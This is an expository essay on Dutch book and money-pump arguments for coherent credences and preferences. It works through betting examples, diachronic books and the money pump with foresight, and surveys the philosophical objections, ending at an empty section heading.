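# Dutch Book and Money-Pump Arguments for Coherent Beliefs and Preferences

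## How can beliefs or preferences expose someone to a sure loss?

A Dutch book argument is meant to show that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Its main premise is that anyone whose degrees of belief break those laws would accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Money-pump arguments apply similar reasoning to preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will apparently pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have used such arguments to defend the standard theory of rational belief and choice, and some writers on AI now use them to predict how very capable systems will behave.

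Each of these arguments rests on a list of bets or trades that are each acceptable to the person but together leave the person worse off in every case. Constructing such a list mostly takes simple arithmetic, but what the loss implies about the person's rationality is contested.

### Credences, prices and the probability axioms

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Dutch book arguments connect credences to the prices of bets. If a bet pays $1 when a proposition is true and nothing otherwise, the $1 is the stake. The seller of the bet receives the price now and owes the stake if the proposition turns out to be true. A person's fair price is the price at which they are equally willing to buy or sell the bet, and the arguments assume that it equals their credence in the proposition times the stake. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek gives the example of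 a coin toss, where a credence of ½ in heads corresponds to a price of 50 cents for a $1 bet on heads.

Three axioms do the work in the standard arguments:

- Non-negativity: no proposition has a probability below 0.
- Normalization: a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has probability 1.
- Finite additivity: if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

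Credences that obey all three are coherent. (Preferences can be coherent too, in a different sense that comes up below.)

### A Dutch book in numbers

Suppose Hall and King are two of several candidates for one office. Let *h* be "Hall wins" and *k* be "King wins". Someone has credence 0.3 in *h*, 0.3 in *k*, and 0.5 in "*h* or *k*", though additivity requires the last to be 0.6. A bookie sells this person a $1 bet on *h* for 30 cents and a $1 bet on *k* for 30 cents, then buys from them a $1 bet on "*h* or *k*" for 50 cents. All three prices are fair by the person's own credences.

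| Net result in cents | Hall wins | King wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought: bet on *h* | +70 | −30 | −30 |
| Bought: bet on *k* | −30 | +70 | −30 |
| Sold: bet on "*h* or *k*" | −50 | −50 | +50 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Together, the two bets on the left-hand side of the bargain pay exactly what the single bet on "*h* or *k*" pays in every case. The person has bought that payoff for 60 cents and sold it for 50, so they lose 10 cents whatever happens.

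The argument also works with other numbers. Let *d* be the credence in *h* plus the credence in *k*, minus the credence in "*h* or *k*". If *d* is positive, the person buys the two separate bets, sells the combined one, and loses *d* dollars in all three cases. If *d* is negative, the bookie reverses every bet and the person loses −*d* dollars in all three cases.

For someone who violates either of the other two axioms, a single bet is enough to guarantee a loss. Someone with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell a $1 bet on it for 90 cents and must then pay out the dollar. Someone with a credence above 1 will buy a $1 bet for more than a dollar. A negative credence means a negative price, so the person would pay someone to take a bet and could never get anything in return.

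### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem generalizes this by showing that for any set of credences that violates the axioms, there is a Dutch book made up of bets at the corresponding fair prices. The theorem alone gives no one a reason to obey the axioms, because it doesn't rule out sure losses for coherent people too. Hájek notes, by analogy, that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, but this is hardly a reason to follow the rule, since everyone who follows it will die too.

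In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse of the Dutch book theorem, that if credences obey the probability axioms, no set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss.

One geometric proof covers both directions. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* credits the approach to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. The credences in *h*, *k* and "*h* or *k*" form a list, *c* = (0.3, 0.3, 0.5). Each possible outcome *w* of the election is a list of ones and zeros in the same order: (1, 0, 1) if Hall wins, (0, 1, 1) if King wins, and (0, 0, 0) if neither does. A set of bets is a list of stakes *S*, with a minus sign for any bet the person sells. The total price is *S·c* (the products of matching entries, added together), and the payoff in outcome *w* is *S·w*. A Dutch book is any *S* for which *S·w* is less than *S·c* in every outcome. In the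 election case, *S* is (1, 1, −1), so the price is 0.1 and the payoff is 0 in every outcome.

Credences obey the axioms exactly when *c* is a weighted average of the possible outcomes. The converse theorem follows from this. If *c* is such an average, the price *S·c* is the same weighted average of the payoffs, and an average cannot exceed every number that goes into it. The person therefore at least breaks even in some outcome.

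To prove the theorem, suppose *c* is not such an average. Let *c\** be the nearest point that is, and set the stakes to *c* − *c\**. Bets with these stakes lose money in every outcome. For the election credences, the nearest coherent point is about (0.267, 0.267, 0.533), so the stakes are about (0.033, 0.033, −0.033). These are the bookie's original bets (buy, buy, sell) at a thirtieth of the size.

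The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that if normalization covers only the truths of propositional logic, a person can satisfy all three axioms and still make a bet that cannot win, such as a bet against "if *b* has property F, then something has property F". Extending the axiom to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths, would fix this, as would narrowing what counts as a sure loss. The converse theorem also needs a limit on the bets allowed, and Kemeny and Lehman considered only finite sets of bets.

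### From the theorem to the argument

The theorem is about numbers, and irrationality does not appear in it. To get from one to the other takes further premises, which Hájek lays out roughly like this:

1. A person's credences match their betting prices.
2. If those prices break the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book at those prices (the theorem).
3. If there is such a book, the person is open to losing money come what may.
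4. Anyone who is open to such losses is irrational.

Only the second step is mathematics. The third assumes that a person who finds each bet acceptable at its price will find the whole set acceptable at the sum of the prices. Some authors call this the package principle. The philosopher Frederic Schick uses the term "value independence" for the general assumption that the value of one bet or trade does not depend on which others are in force.

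The bookie needs no special knowledge of how the election will go. Hájek notes that he need not be cunning or even hostile, since a bumbling bookie could sell the same three bets by accident. Philosophers have objected to the first, third and fourth steps of the argument, and much of the literature is about whether any version of it succeeds.

### What Ramsey and de Finetti wrote

The argument goes back to "Truth and Probability", which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926, though the essay says very little about bets that lose whatever happens. Ramsey's main claim is that degrees of belief that broke the laws of probability would be inconsistent, because they would violate the laws of preference between options. He wrote that a person with such beliefs would choose differently depending on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". He then adds, only in passing,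 that such a person could have "a book made against him by a cunning bettor".

The election example fits Ramsey's description well, because the same payoff gets two different prices when it is packaged in two ways. The sure loss is a symptom of this inconsistent pricing, and on a common reading of Ramsey it is only a dramatic way of displaying it. Ramsey also reached the same conclusion separately, by listing axioms for rational preference and showing that anyone who satisfies them can be represented as having credences that obey the probability laws. He seems to have known the converse of the Dutch book theorem as well, though no proof by him survives.

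De Finetti arrived at the idea independently, and his best-known statement of it dates from 1937. He *defined* a person's degree of belief as the price at which they will bet, divided by the stake. On that definition, a credence cannot differ from the betting rate, so Hájek's first premise needs no defence. "Coherent" is de Finetti's word for credences against which nobody can make a Dutch book. By the theorem and its converse, these are exactly the credences that obey the axioms. Like Ramsey, he took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency.

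De Finetti rejected countable additivity as a constraint on rational belief, even though a Dutch book with infinitely many bets can guarantee a loss for anyone who violates it. Countable additivity extends the third axiom to infinite lists of incompatible propositions. It rules out spreading credence evenly over an infinite list of possibilities.

### Losses built up over time

The bets described so far could all be made at once. A diachronic Dutch book guarantees a loss through bets made at two or more times, each acceptable when the bookie offers it. Some authors call it a Dutch strategy.

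These constructions use conditional credences. A person's credence in A given B is their credence in "A and B" divided by their credence in B. It serves as the fair price of a conditional bet, which pays $1 if A and B are both true, pays nothing if B is true and A is false, and is refunded in full if B is false.

The first target is Reflection, a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It requires that one's present credence in A, on the supposition that one's later credence in A will be *r*, also be *r*. Imagine a woman who on Monday is planning a picnic for Saturday. She has credence 0.5 that by Friday her credence in rain will be exactly 0.6. But she knows that she grows hopeful as picnics get closer, so her present credence in rain, on the supposition that her Friday credence is 0.6, is 0.8. Reflection requires it to be 0.6. The bookie proceeds in three steps.

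1. On Monday she pays $16 for a bet that pays $20 if it rains, conditional on her Friday credence being 0.6. If it is anything else, she gets her $16 back.
2. Also on Monday, she pays $2 for a bet that pays $4 if her Friday credence is 0.6.
3. On Friday, if her credence is indeed 0.6, she sells the bookie a bet that pays $20 if it rains, for $12.

| Net result in dollars | Friday credence 0.6, rain | Friday credence 0.6, no rain | Some other Friday credence |
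|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +4 | −16 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Bet 3 | −8 | +12 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The payoffs of bets 1 and 3 cancel whether or not it rains. She paid $16 for a claim to $20 if it rains and sold an identical claim for $12, so she loses $4 on the pair. That happens only if her Friday credence is 0.6, but when the second bet is included, she loses $2 whether or not her credence is 0.6.

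In general, if her credence in A given the later credence *r* is *x*, and her credence that she will have that later credence is *q*, her loss is (*x* − *r*) × *q* × the stake. If *x* is lower than *r*, the bookie reverses all the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version has four bets because it splits the conditional bet into two ordinary ones. In the picnic case, those two would be an $8 bet that pays $20 if her Friday credence is 0.6 and it rains, and an $8 bet that pays $16 if her Friday credence is something else.

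People can also face a sure loss if they plan to respond to evidence by a rule other than conditionalization, the standard one. Under conditionalization, a person who learns exactly E should set their new credence in A equal to their old credence in A given E. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who announce a different rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. William Talbott works through it in a short 2008 supplement, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

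In Talbott's example, the agent is about to learn whether T is true, and nothing else. Her credence in T is 0.2 and her credence in S given T is 0.5, but she plans to raise her credence in S to 0.6 if she learns T. Before she learns whether T is true, the bookie sells her, for 2 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if T is true. He also buys from her, for 50 cents, a $1 bet on S conditional on T. If T is false, the conditional bet is called off and she is down 2 cents. If T is true, she gains 8 cents on the first bet, and the bookie sells her a $1 bet on S at her new price of 60 cents. She loses 10 cents by selling a bet on S for 50 cents and buying it back for 60, so she is down 2 cents overall, whether S is true or false.

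This case has the same structure as the picnic case, with the directions reversed. The loss is again the difference between two credences multiplied by the chance that the condition on the bets is met, or (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.2. The condition here is a piece of evidence, whereas in the picnic case it was a fact about the woman's own later opinion.

Lewis's construction depends on several assumptions about the evidence and the agent's plan. The agent must know in advance what she might learn, and the possible lessons must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will be true. She must learn that one and nothing stronger. She must also have decided how she will respond before the evidence arrives, because the bookie has to know on the first day whether to buy or sell. Van Fraassen pointed out that the bookie has no such strategy against someone who follows no rule and simply ends up with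 a credence that differs from the old conditional one. If the agent has a plan but may not follow it, a side bet on whether she does can restore the sure loss in some cases. Conversely, Brian Skyrms showed in 1987 that people who plan to conditionalize are safe from books of this kind.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the Dutch book argument for Reflection works only if the agent is assumed to have a kind of infallibility. Without that assumption, according to the paper, someone who violates Reflection but obeys the probability axioms and conditionalization faces no sure loss, while someone who follows a rival updating rule still does.

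### Preferences and the money pump

Bets put a price on belief. The corresponding construction for preferences can do without probabilities altogether, although the theory it defends is full of them. That theory is expected utility theory, and its objects are prospects: probability distributions over final outcomes, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. According to the theory there is a way of assigning a number, a utility, to each outcome so that a person always prefers the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses four axioms that together entail this for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes:

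- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one to the other or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y by the person's lights, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the person prefers X to Y, they also prefer a lottery between X and some third prospect Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between X and Z is worse.

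Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent, in the sense of the word that applies to preferences.

The original money pump concerns transitivity. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A university department offers Mr. S. three jobs: (a) a full professorship at $5,000, (b) an associate professorship at $5,500, or (c) an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers *a* to *b* because the higher rank outweighs the small difference in pay, and he prefers *b* to *c* for the same reason. But he prefers *c* to *a* because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank. His preferences therefore form a cycle, whereas transitivity requires him to prefer *a* to *c*.

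Mr. S. has contract *c*, but he prefers an associate professorship, *b*, to *c*. He also prefers a full professorship, *a*, to *b*, and *c* to *a*. He pays the department head $25 to exchange *c* for *b*, then another $25 to exchange *b* for *a*. Since he prefers *c* to *a*, the department head can offer him *c* again for a third $25. If Mr. S. accepts, he has the contract he began with and is $75 poorer, and the department head can repeat the trades.

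Each payment has to be small enough that the trade still looks worthwhile. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so there should be some cost, perhaps a tiny one, that they would accept to get it.

The 1955 paper may not have been meant as a money-pump argument in the modern sense. The problem it states is that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, since whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson suspects that the bribes only illustrate this problem. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips introduced the term "money pump" in a 1965 paper.

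Davidson and colleagues also describe a loss that involves no payments. Suppose a person sees no difference in value between any two adjacent goods in a long series, yet thinks the first clearly better than the last. They will swap the first for the second, the second for the third, and so on, considering each trade even, and end up with something they regard as worse than what they started with.

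Ordinary tastes can also produce cyclic preferences. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth compares one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste a difference of one lump, so for health reasons prefers one lump to two and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

Mr. S. treats every offer as though it were the last he will get. Gustafsson sets a stricter standard for a money-pump argument, in which the person must know from the start exactly which offers are coming and still pay for something they could have kept for free. Someone who knew that much might turn down the department head's first offer, and Gustafsson designs other money pumps that work on people who look ahead.

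## Does exposure to a sure loss show that beliefs are irrational?

The person in the election example loses 10 cents because they pay 60 cents for two bets that together amount to the one they sold for 50. Frederic Schick objected in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986) that those credences don't require anyone to pay the 60 cents. The person values a bet on *h* at 30 cents when it is the only bet in force, and the same is true of a bet on *k*. But holding both amounts to holding a bet on "*h* or *k*", which the person values at 50 cents. They can refuse to pay more than that for the pair, and then the bookie makes nothing.

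So the bookie's profit depends on both value independence and the credences. If the person gives up either one, the sure loss disappears, so the loss doesn't show which was at fault.

Schick exempts single-bet Dutch books from his objection, since they involve no separate values to add. The objection still applies to the Dutch book argument for additivity, the axiom with the most content.

Offering the bets one at a time doesn't help the bookie either. Once the person has bought the bet on *h* for 30 cents, adding a bet on *k* would raise the value of their holding from 30 cents to 50. The bet on *k* is therefore worth only 20 cents to them, and they turn it down at 30. Schick extends the point to money pumps, where a person can take account of the trades they have already made. Schick still agrees that such credences are incoherent, but not because a bookie could exploit them.

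Armendt (1993) replies in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* that the sure loss only illustrates the real fault, which is giving one option two different values at the same time. He follows the common reading of Ramsey here, and calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency". On this view, rationality requires avoiding the inconsistency even when it leads to no loss. A large enough reward might make incoherent credences worth having, but they would still be irrational.

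Does the person in the election example value one option in two ways? Additivity needs two equalities:

value of the bet on *h* + value of the bet on *k* = value of both bets together = value of the bet on "*h* or *k*"

The right-hand equality is hard to deny, since the payoffs are identical. The left-hand equality is value independence. A person who follows Schick values both the pair and the combined bet at 50 cents, and so has only one price for that payoff. Armendt concedes that this leaves a gap, and tries to close it by asking what reason anyone could have for rejecting the left-hand equality.

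Someone might accept either of two bets but refuse both together because they need bus fare. For example, a person has $2, the bus home costs $1 and a cab costs $6. They would gladly risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows 6, and would take the same bet on a 5, but they won't take both because losing both would mean walking home. Armendt answers that dollars are a poor measure of what is at stake here, so the bets should pay in units of value instead. If the person still objects, presumably they think the two losses together are worse than the sum of each loss alone. But then they should also object to doubling the stake on a single bet, and their betting rate for one proposition would vary with the stake. The Dutch book argument already assumes that credences don't vary in this way. A person's confidence that a storm is coming is supposed to be the same whether they stand to lose a boat or merely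 have to carry an umbrella.

This is a good answer to people who are motivated by a dislike of compounded losses. It is weaker against someone who prices every package of bets by what it pays. That person can keep the same betting rate at every stake and still value the two election bets at 30 cents each and the pair at 50. The answer also doesn't cover the opposite violation, such as credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, where the combined bet is worth more than its parts. Armendt says only that nobody has made a good case that such valuations are widespread, which may be enough to defend an illustration but not enough for a proof.

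### Turning the bets around

Hájek's *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005) points out a different problem. At fair prices, the person and the bookie can just as well swap sides. In what Hájek calls a Good Book, the person sells the bets on *h* and *k* for 30 cents each and buys the bet on "*h* or *k*" for 50. The payoffs cancel as before, and the person is 10 cents richer whoever wins.

Reversing a Dutch book made of fair bets produces a Good Book, which guarantees a gain, so everyone who violates the axioms could make a sure gain at their own fair prices. Coherent people never could, because reversing their Good Book would produce a Dutch book against them. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them. The Dutch book argument, as philosophers usually state it, is therefore invalid, because it infers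 irrationality from the possible loss and ignores the possible gain.

Defenders of the Dutch Book argument can't consistently object that no bookie would offer a Good Book, because they have always said that it doesn't matter whether cunning bookies exist.

Hájek's repair is to consider all the bets that a person regards as "fair-or-favorable", since people accept bets they think are to their advantage as well as bets they think are exactly even. With this change, incoherent people can still suffer sure losses and coherent people still cannot, because each bet a coherent person accepts has an expected gain of at least zero by their own credences. But everyone can now make sure gains, including coherent people. For example, suppose a coherent person has credences of 0.3 in *h*, 0.3 in *k* and 0.6 in "*h* or *k*". If someone sells them the bets on *h* and *k* for 25 cents each and buys the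 bet on "*h* or *k*" from them for 60 cents, they make 10 cents in every case. Only sure losses now distinguish incoherent people from coherent ones, so sure losses and sure gains are no longer symmetrical.

Hájek finds this version in Ramsey, whose remark about the "cunning bettor" does not require each bet to be exactly fair. Ramsey also described the traditional way of measuring a belief as finding the lowest odds a person will accept, and anyone who accepts those odds will accept better ones. Schick's objection still applies to the repaired argument, because the person still has to pay 60 cents for a pair of bets that they value at 50.

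### From bad odds to bad beliefs

The Dutch book argument is supposed to show that incoherent beliefs are irrational, but losing money is a practical harm. Ramsey and de Finetti linked the loss to the beliefs by defining credences in terms of betting or preference. On that view, incoherent credences are inconsistent preferences.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, rejects the definition of a credence as a willingness to bet. If a being with beliefs but no preferences were more confident that P is true than that "P or Q" is true, its beliefs would be flawed, even though it has no preferences that could be inconsistent. Credences also do much more than guide choices. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that a person's confidence that a stranger is in the house explains their fear, and that patients' confidence that they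 are taking effective medicine can improve their health. It would be arbitrary to define a credence by only one of its many effects.

The older view also contains a tension. Asking whether credences should obey the probability axioms presupposes that someone might believe P strongly without believing "P or Q" strongly enough. Christensen asks why, if a belief can occur without the other beliefs that ought to accompany it, it couldn't also occur without the betting preferences that ought to accompany it.

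The 1996 paper replaces the definition with a claim about justification, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, a credence sanctions the matching odds as fair. A credence of 2/3, for example, sanctions staking $200 against a bookmaker's $100.
2. If someone could work out, without knowing any facts about how the world will turn out, how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, there is something wrong with those odds.
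3. If a single set of beliefs sanctions each of those odds, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

"Sanctions" here doesn't mean that the person will or should bet. A person who dislikes risk may be right to keep the $200. The bookie can find the sure loss without knowing who will win the election, so the defect is internal to the beliefs, like the defect in believing P while disbelieving "P or Q", rather than a poor fit with the facts. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for the probability axioms and says that it is not a conclusive proof.

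The Dutch book argument may be circular, because the match between credences and odds is also part of expected utility theory, which already assumes coherence. Christensen replies that people can see the connection between confidence and fair odds without knowing the laws of probability. That seems right for single bets, but it's less clear for sets of bets.

Patrick Maher replied in *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* (1997) that Christensen's argument and others like it fail once their terms are made precise. One difficulty is that people don't always value money in proportion to its amount. Someone with a coherent credence of ½ in heads might like the prospect of a big win so much that risking $100 to win $90 seems an even bet. If they make that bet on both heads and tails, they lose $10 however the coin lands, but their beliefs are not to blame. The phrase "other things being equal"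 is meant to exclude such cases, and Christensen later made the restriction explicit by considering only agents who care about money alone and value every dollar equally.

In *Coherence and Epistemic Rationality*, the philosopher Susan Vineberg denies that rationality requires coherence and argues that incoherent credences need not involve fallacious reasoning. She has also objected to Christensen's approach, arguing that judging a bet to be fair already involves preferences. If so, the argument is still partly about practical matters.

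The argument also still seems to depend on value independence. Each price in the election example may be fair for a bet taken alone, so something is wrong with the set of prices only if two bets that are fair separately must also be fair together. Restricting the argument to people who care only about dollars excludes the bus passenger and the lover of big wins, but someone who cares only about dollars could still price the election bets at 30 cents each and the pair at 50. Schick questioned the assumption that the fairness of one bet can't depend on whether another is in force, though many people will reasonably find it obvious for such a person.

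Wolfgang Schwarz tries to build the assumption into the case in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018). For any person with incoherent credences, there could be another with the same credences who cares only about the payoff of the transaction at hand. If a bookie offers this second person a Dutch book, they lose money while trying to get as much as possible, and Schwarz concludes that the fault must lie in their beliefs. Someone with such narrow desires and coherent credences would never face a sure loss, but someone with the same incoherent credences who considered all the bets together could also avoid one. A critic can therefore still blame the combination of narrow desires and incoherent credences.

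Maher advised giving up Dutch books and relying on representation theorems like Ramsey's, which show that coherent credences and utilities can be fitted to any preferences that obey certain axioms. But Christensen argued in 2001 that coherent credences can fit a person's preferences without being the credences the person actually has. He cited Lyle Zynda's proof that incoherent credences can fit the same preferences equally well if they combine with utilities by a different rule. Armendt adds that someone who doubts that values add up will also doubt the axioms that guarantee it, and Richard Jeffrey admitted that an axiom in his own theory "is there because we need it".

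### When the bets come at different times

The idea that a person's beliefs at one moment should fit together gives at least some support to the case for coherence at a single time. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets are fair by the credences the person has at different times. Christensen argued in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) that a sure loss from such bets is much weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss from bets that are fair by the person's credences at one time.

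One of Christensen's examples is a drug called LSQ that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose someone knows they have just taken it and expects to be nearly certain in an hour that they can fly. On the supposition that they will have that later credence, they should surely have almost no confidence now that they will be able to fly. But Reflection requires them to be nearly certain on that supposition, and a bookie who knows about the drug can offer bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who has the sensible low credence instead.

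Another example is a husband and wife with a joint account. Say the husband has credence 0.6 in rain and the wife 0.4. A bookie sells the husband a bet that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents and buys the same bet from the wife for 40 cents, so the account loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Nobody thinks this loss makes it irrational for married people to disagree about the weather.

The same trick works on anyone who changes their mind, if the bookie knows in advance how their credence will change. If a woman's credence in a proposition is 0.5 today and the bookie knows that it will be 0.7 tomorrow, he buys a $1 bet on it from her today for 50 cents and sells it back tomorrow for 70. She may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning evidence that the bookie already had.

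In each case the loss shows that two sets of credences conflict, but some further reason is needed to show that they ought to agree. Most philosophers think there is such a reason when one person has both sets at the same time, but there plainly isn't one when the sets belong to a sober person and their later drugged self.

Christensen's examples are very damaging to the Dutch book argument for Reflection. The argument for conditionalization is harder to dismiss, because its defenders say that it concerns a person's state at one time, not their beliefs at two times. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, Skyrms (1993) says that the target is an "epistemic strategy", meaning a person's credences today together with a rule for changing them in response to what they observe. Armendt similarly says in *Dutch Strategies for Diachronic Rules* that the target is a commitment to a pattern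 of belief revision. The person has both the credences and the commitment on the first day, so any conflict between them exists on that day. The wife, by contrast, has no commitment to adopting her husband's credences.

Skyrms also answers an objection from Maher, who had argued that a person would see the loss coming and refuse the bets on the first day. Suppose the agent in Talbott's example, who has credence 0.5 in S given T but plans to move to 0.6 on learning T, refuses every bet at the start. If T turns out to be true, the bookie can still offer her a $1 bet on S for 60 cents, and she knows she will accept it. By her present credences, that bet would be worth only 50 cents, so she expects to lose 10 cents if T is true. Her credence in T is 0.2, so refusing has an expected cost of 2 cents, exactly what she would lose for certain by accepting all the bets. If the bookie adds a tiny bonus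 to each bet, she will prefer the sure loss because it comes with more bonuses.

Skyrms agrees with Maher that rationality does not require putting coherence above everything else, and says that the proof does not show that anyone must have an updating rule.

Christensen (1996) replies that the answer depends on what kind of commitment the person has. A mere disposition isn't enough. If someone heard that a friend was trying to quit smoking, they might be so moved that they would become confident of the friend's success, yet they might have no inclination now to bet on it. Some commitments aren't enough either. In an example of Maher's, a superior being offers a person eternal bliss for coming to believe that pigs can fly. The person might resolve to acquire the belief, perhaps by taking drugs, and still see no reason to bet that pigs can fly.

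Suppose instead that the person regards the planned credence as the reasonable one to have on the evidence. Christensen describes a diner whose credence in enjoying dinner, given that the party goes to a restaurant called Thong Thai, is 0.9. The diner plans to lower it to 0.8 on learning that the party will go there. If this plan already sanctions odds, the diner has two fair prices today, 90 cents and 80 cents, for the same $1 conditional bet. The bookie can sell the bet at 90 and buy it back at 80 today, with a side bet on the restaurant to cover the case where the party goes elsewhere. So if Skyrms and Armendt are right about the target, an ordinary Dutch book is enough and the diachronic one is unnecessary.

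Christensen suggests that regarding a plan as reasonable in this sense may mean having certain beliefs about the rule, and that general confidence in the rule is not enough. For example, a poker guide might misprint the chance of completing a straight as 0.05 for two equally common types of hand, when the true chances are 0.025 and 0.075. A player who knows only that the guide gives 0.05 for their next hand should have credence 0.05, even though both entries are wrong. To endorse a rule properly, a person has to endorse each entry in it. For the diner, this means having credence 0.8 in enjoying dinner, on the supposition that they learn only that the party is going to Thong Thai and that their rule then gives 0.8. That credence conflicts with the 0.9 they already have, and they hold both at the same time.

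Even this version needs assumptions like Lewis's about what the diner will learn, and the further assumption that the diner won't become certain of Thong Thai by mistake. Christensen thinks this version is weaker than the argument for coherence at a single time but better than the diachronic one. It also doesn't support Reflection, because the person who has taken LSQ does not regard the credence it will produce as reasonable.

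## Can someone with cyclic or incomplete preferences avoid being exploited?

The coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one has cyclic preferences. Call the cups with one, two and three lumps A, B and C, and let A− be cup A with the drinker a penny poorer. The drinker prefers A to A−, but still prefers A− to B, and prefers C to both A and A−.

Suppose the drinker has A, and a seller will offer to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A−. Someone who takes each offer as it comes, like Mr. S., ends up paying for the cup they started with. But as Schick pointed out, a person who sees the offers coming can refuse. Backward induction, which means choosing now by first working out what one would choose at each later step, shows where they would stop:

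1. At the third offer, holding B, the drinker would accept A−.
2. At the second offer, holding C, accepting B would therefore lead to A−. They prefer C, so they would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting C therefore means ending with C, and refusing means ending with A. They prefer C, so they accept.

The drinker makes one free trade, stops at C and never pays for A.

### Pumps that work on people who look ahead

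Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a more persistent seller, who repeats any offer the drinker refuses, making up to three offers in all. In the last round the drinker accepts whatever the seller offers, trading A for C, C for B, or B for A−. In the second round, a drinker holding C trades it for B, because this leads to A−, which they prefer to the B they would end with if they refused. A drinker still holding A trades it for C, because this leads to B, which they prefer to the C they would end with if they refused. In the first round, then, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so the drinker accepts. Two trades later they hold A−, having paid to get back the A they started with.

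This calculation depends on predicting what the drinker would do after refusing the first offer, but by the same calculation, refusing is irrational. Someone who has just acted irrationally might do so again. If they might choose C by mistake, for instance, refusing would look better than accepting, because they prefer C to A−.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem by changing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the drinker again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series. The table starts with the last offer because backward induction starts there.

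| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, from the third offer | Accept |
| First: pay a penny and keep A | A− | B, from the second offer | Accept |

So the drinker pays the penny straight away, although refusing all three offers would have left them with A for nothing.

Because every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, the argument can use a weaker assumption about future rationality. The drinker only has to stay rational, and trust themselves to stay rational, at points they could reach by rational choices, so the proof doesn't depend on how they would behave after a mistake. If refusing the first offer were rational, the drinker would still be rational at the second. Suppose refusing the second offer were rational too. They would then expect to take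 C at the third, but they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer cannot be rational. They would therefore take B at the second offer. But they prefer A− to B, so refusing the first offer cannot be rational either.

The same kind of proof does not work for the persistent seller. It would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A−, but if accepting were a mistake, the proof could not establish what the drinker would do next.

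The loss can also be much larger than a penny. Suppose the drinker would still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the preferred cup in each pair cost a cent more than the other, however much both cost. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series backwards, raising the price by a cent at each step, until it has about a hundred million offers and the first, which the drinker accepts, is to keep A for $1,000,000.02.

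Gustafsson (2024) repeats the argument in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* because some philosophers still relied on foresight as a defence.

### Is the payment a sign of irrationality?

Once the drinker has worked out their later choices, paying looks sensible, because they would never end up keeping A and they prefer A− to B. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the preferences, but he blames the preferences themselves, since only the cycle stops the drinker from keeping A.

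This argument also applies to people who will never meet such a seller, which is most people. Gustafsson assumes that if a combination of preferences would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. The joint paper is more cautious and leaves open whether being exploitable shows that a person is irrational.

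One way to resist is to describe the outcomes more finely. The drinker may prefer A− to B and yet prefer B to "A− when I could have had A". If so, they can refuse the first offer without going against any preference. Gustafsson replies that if people could divide up outcomes however they liked, some finer description would excuse any series of choices. The proposed limit is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Gustafsson then argues that rationality does require indifference here. If the drinker knows they won't keep A whatever they do at the first offer, the chance of a free A is effectively already lost, and a lost chance should not affect what they want now.

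This reply requires a view about what it is reasonable to care about, in addition to rules about how preferences fit together. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of decision. Someone who hates being exploited may not see why the description of an outcome should leave out whether they were exploited.

### Self-regulation

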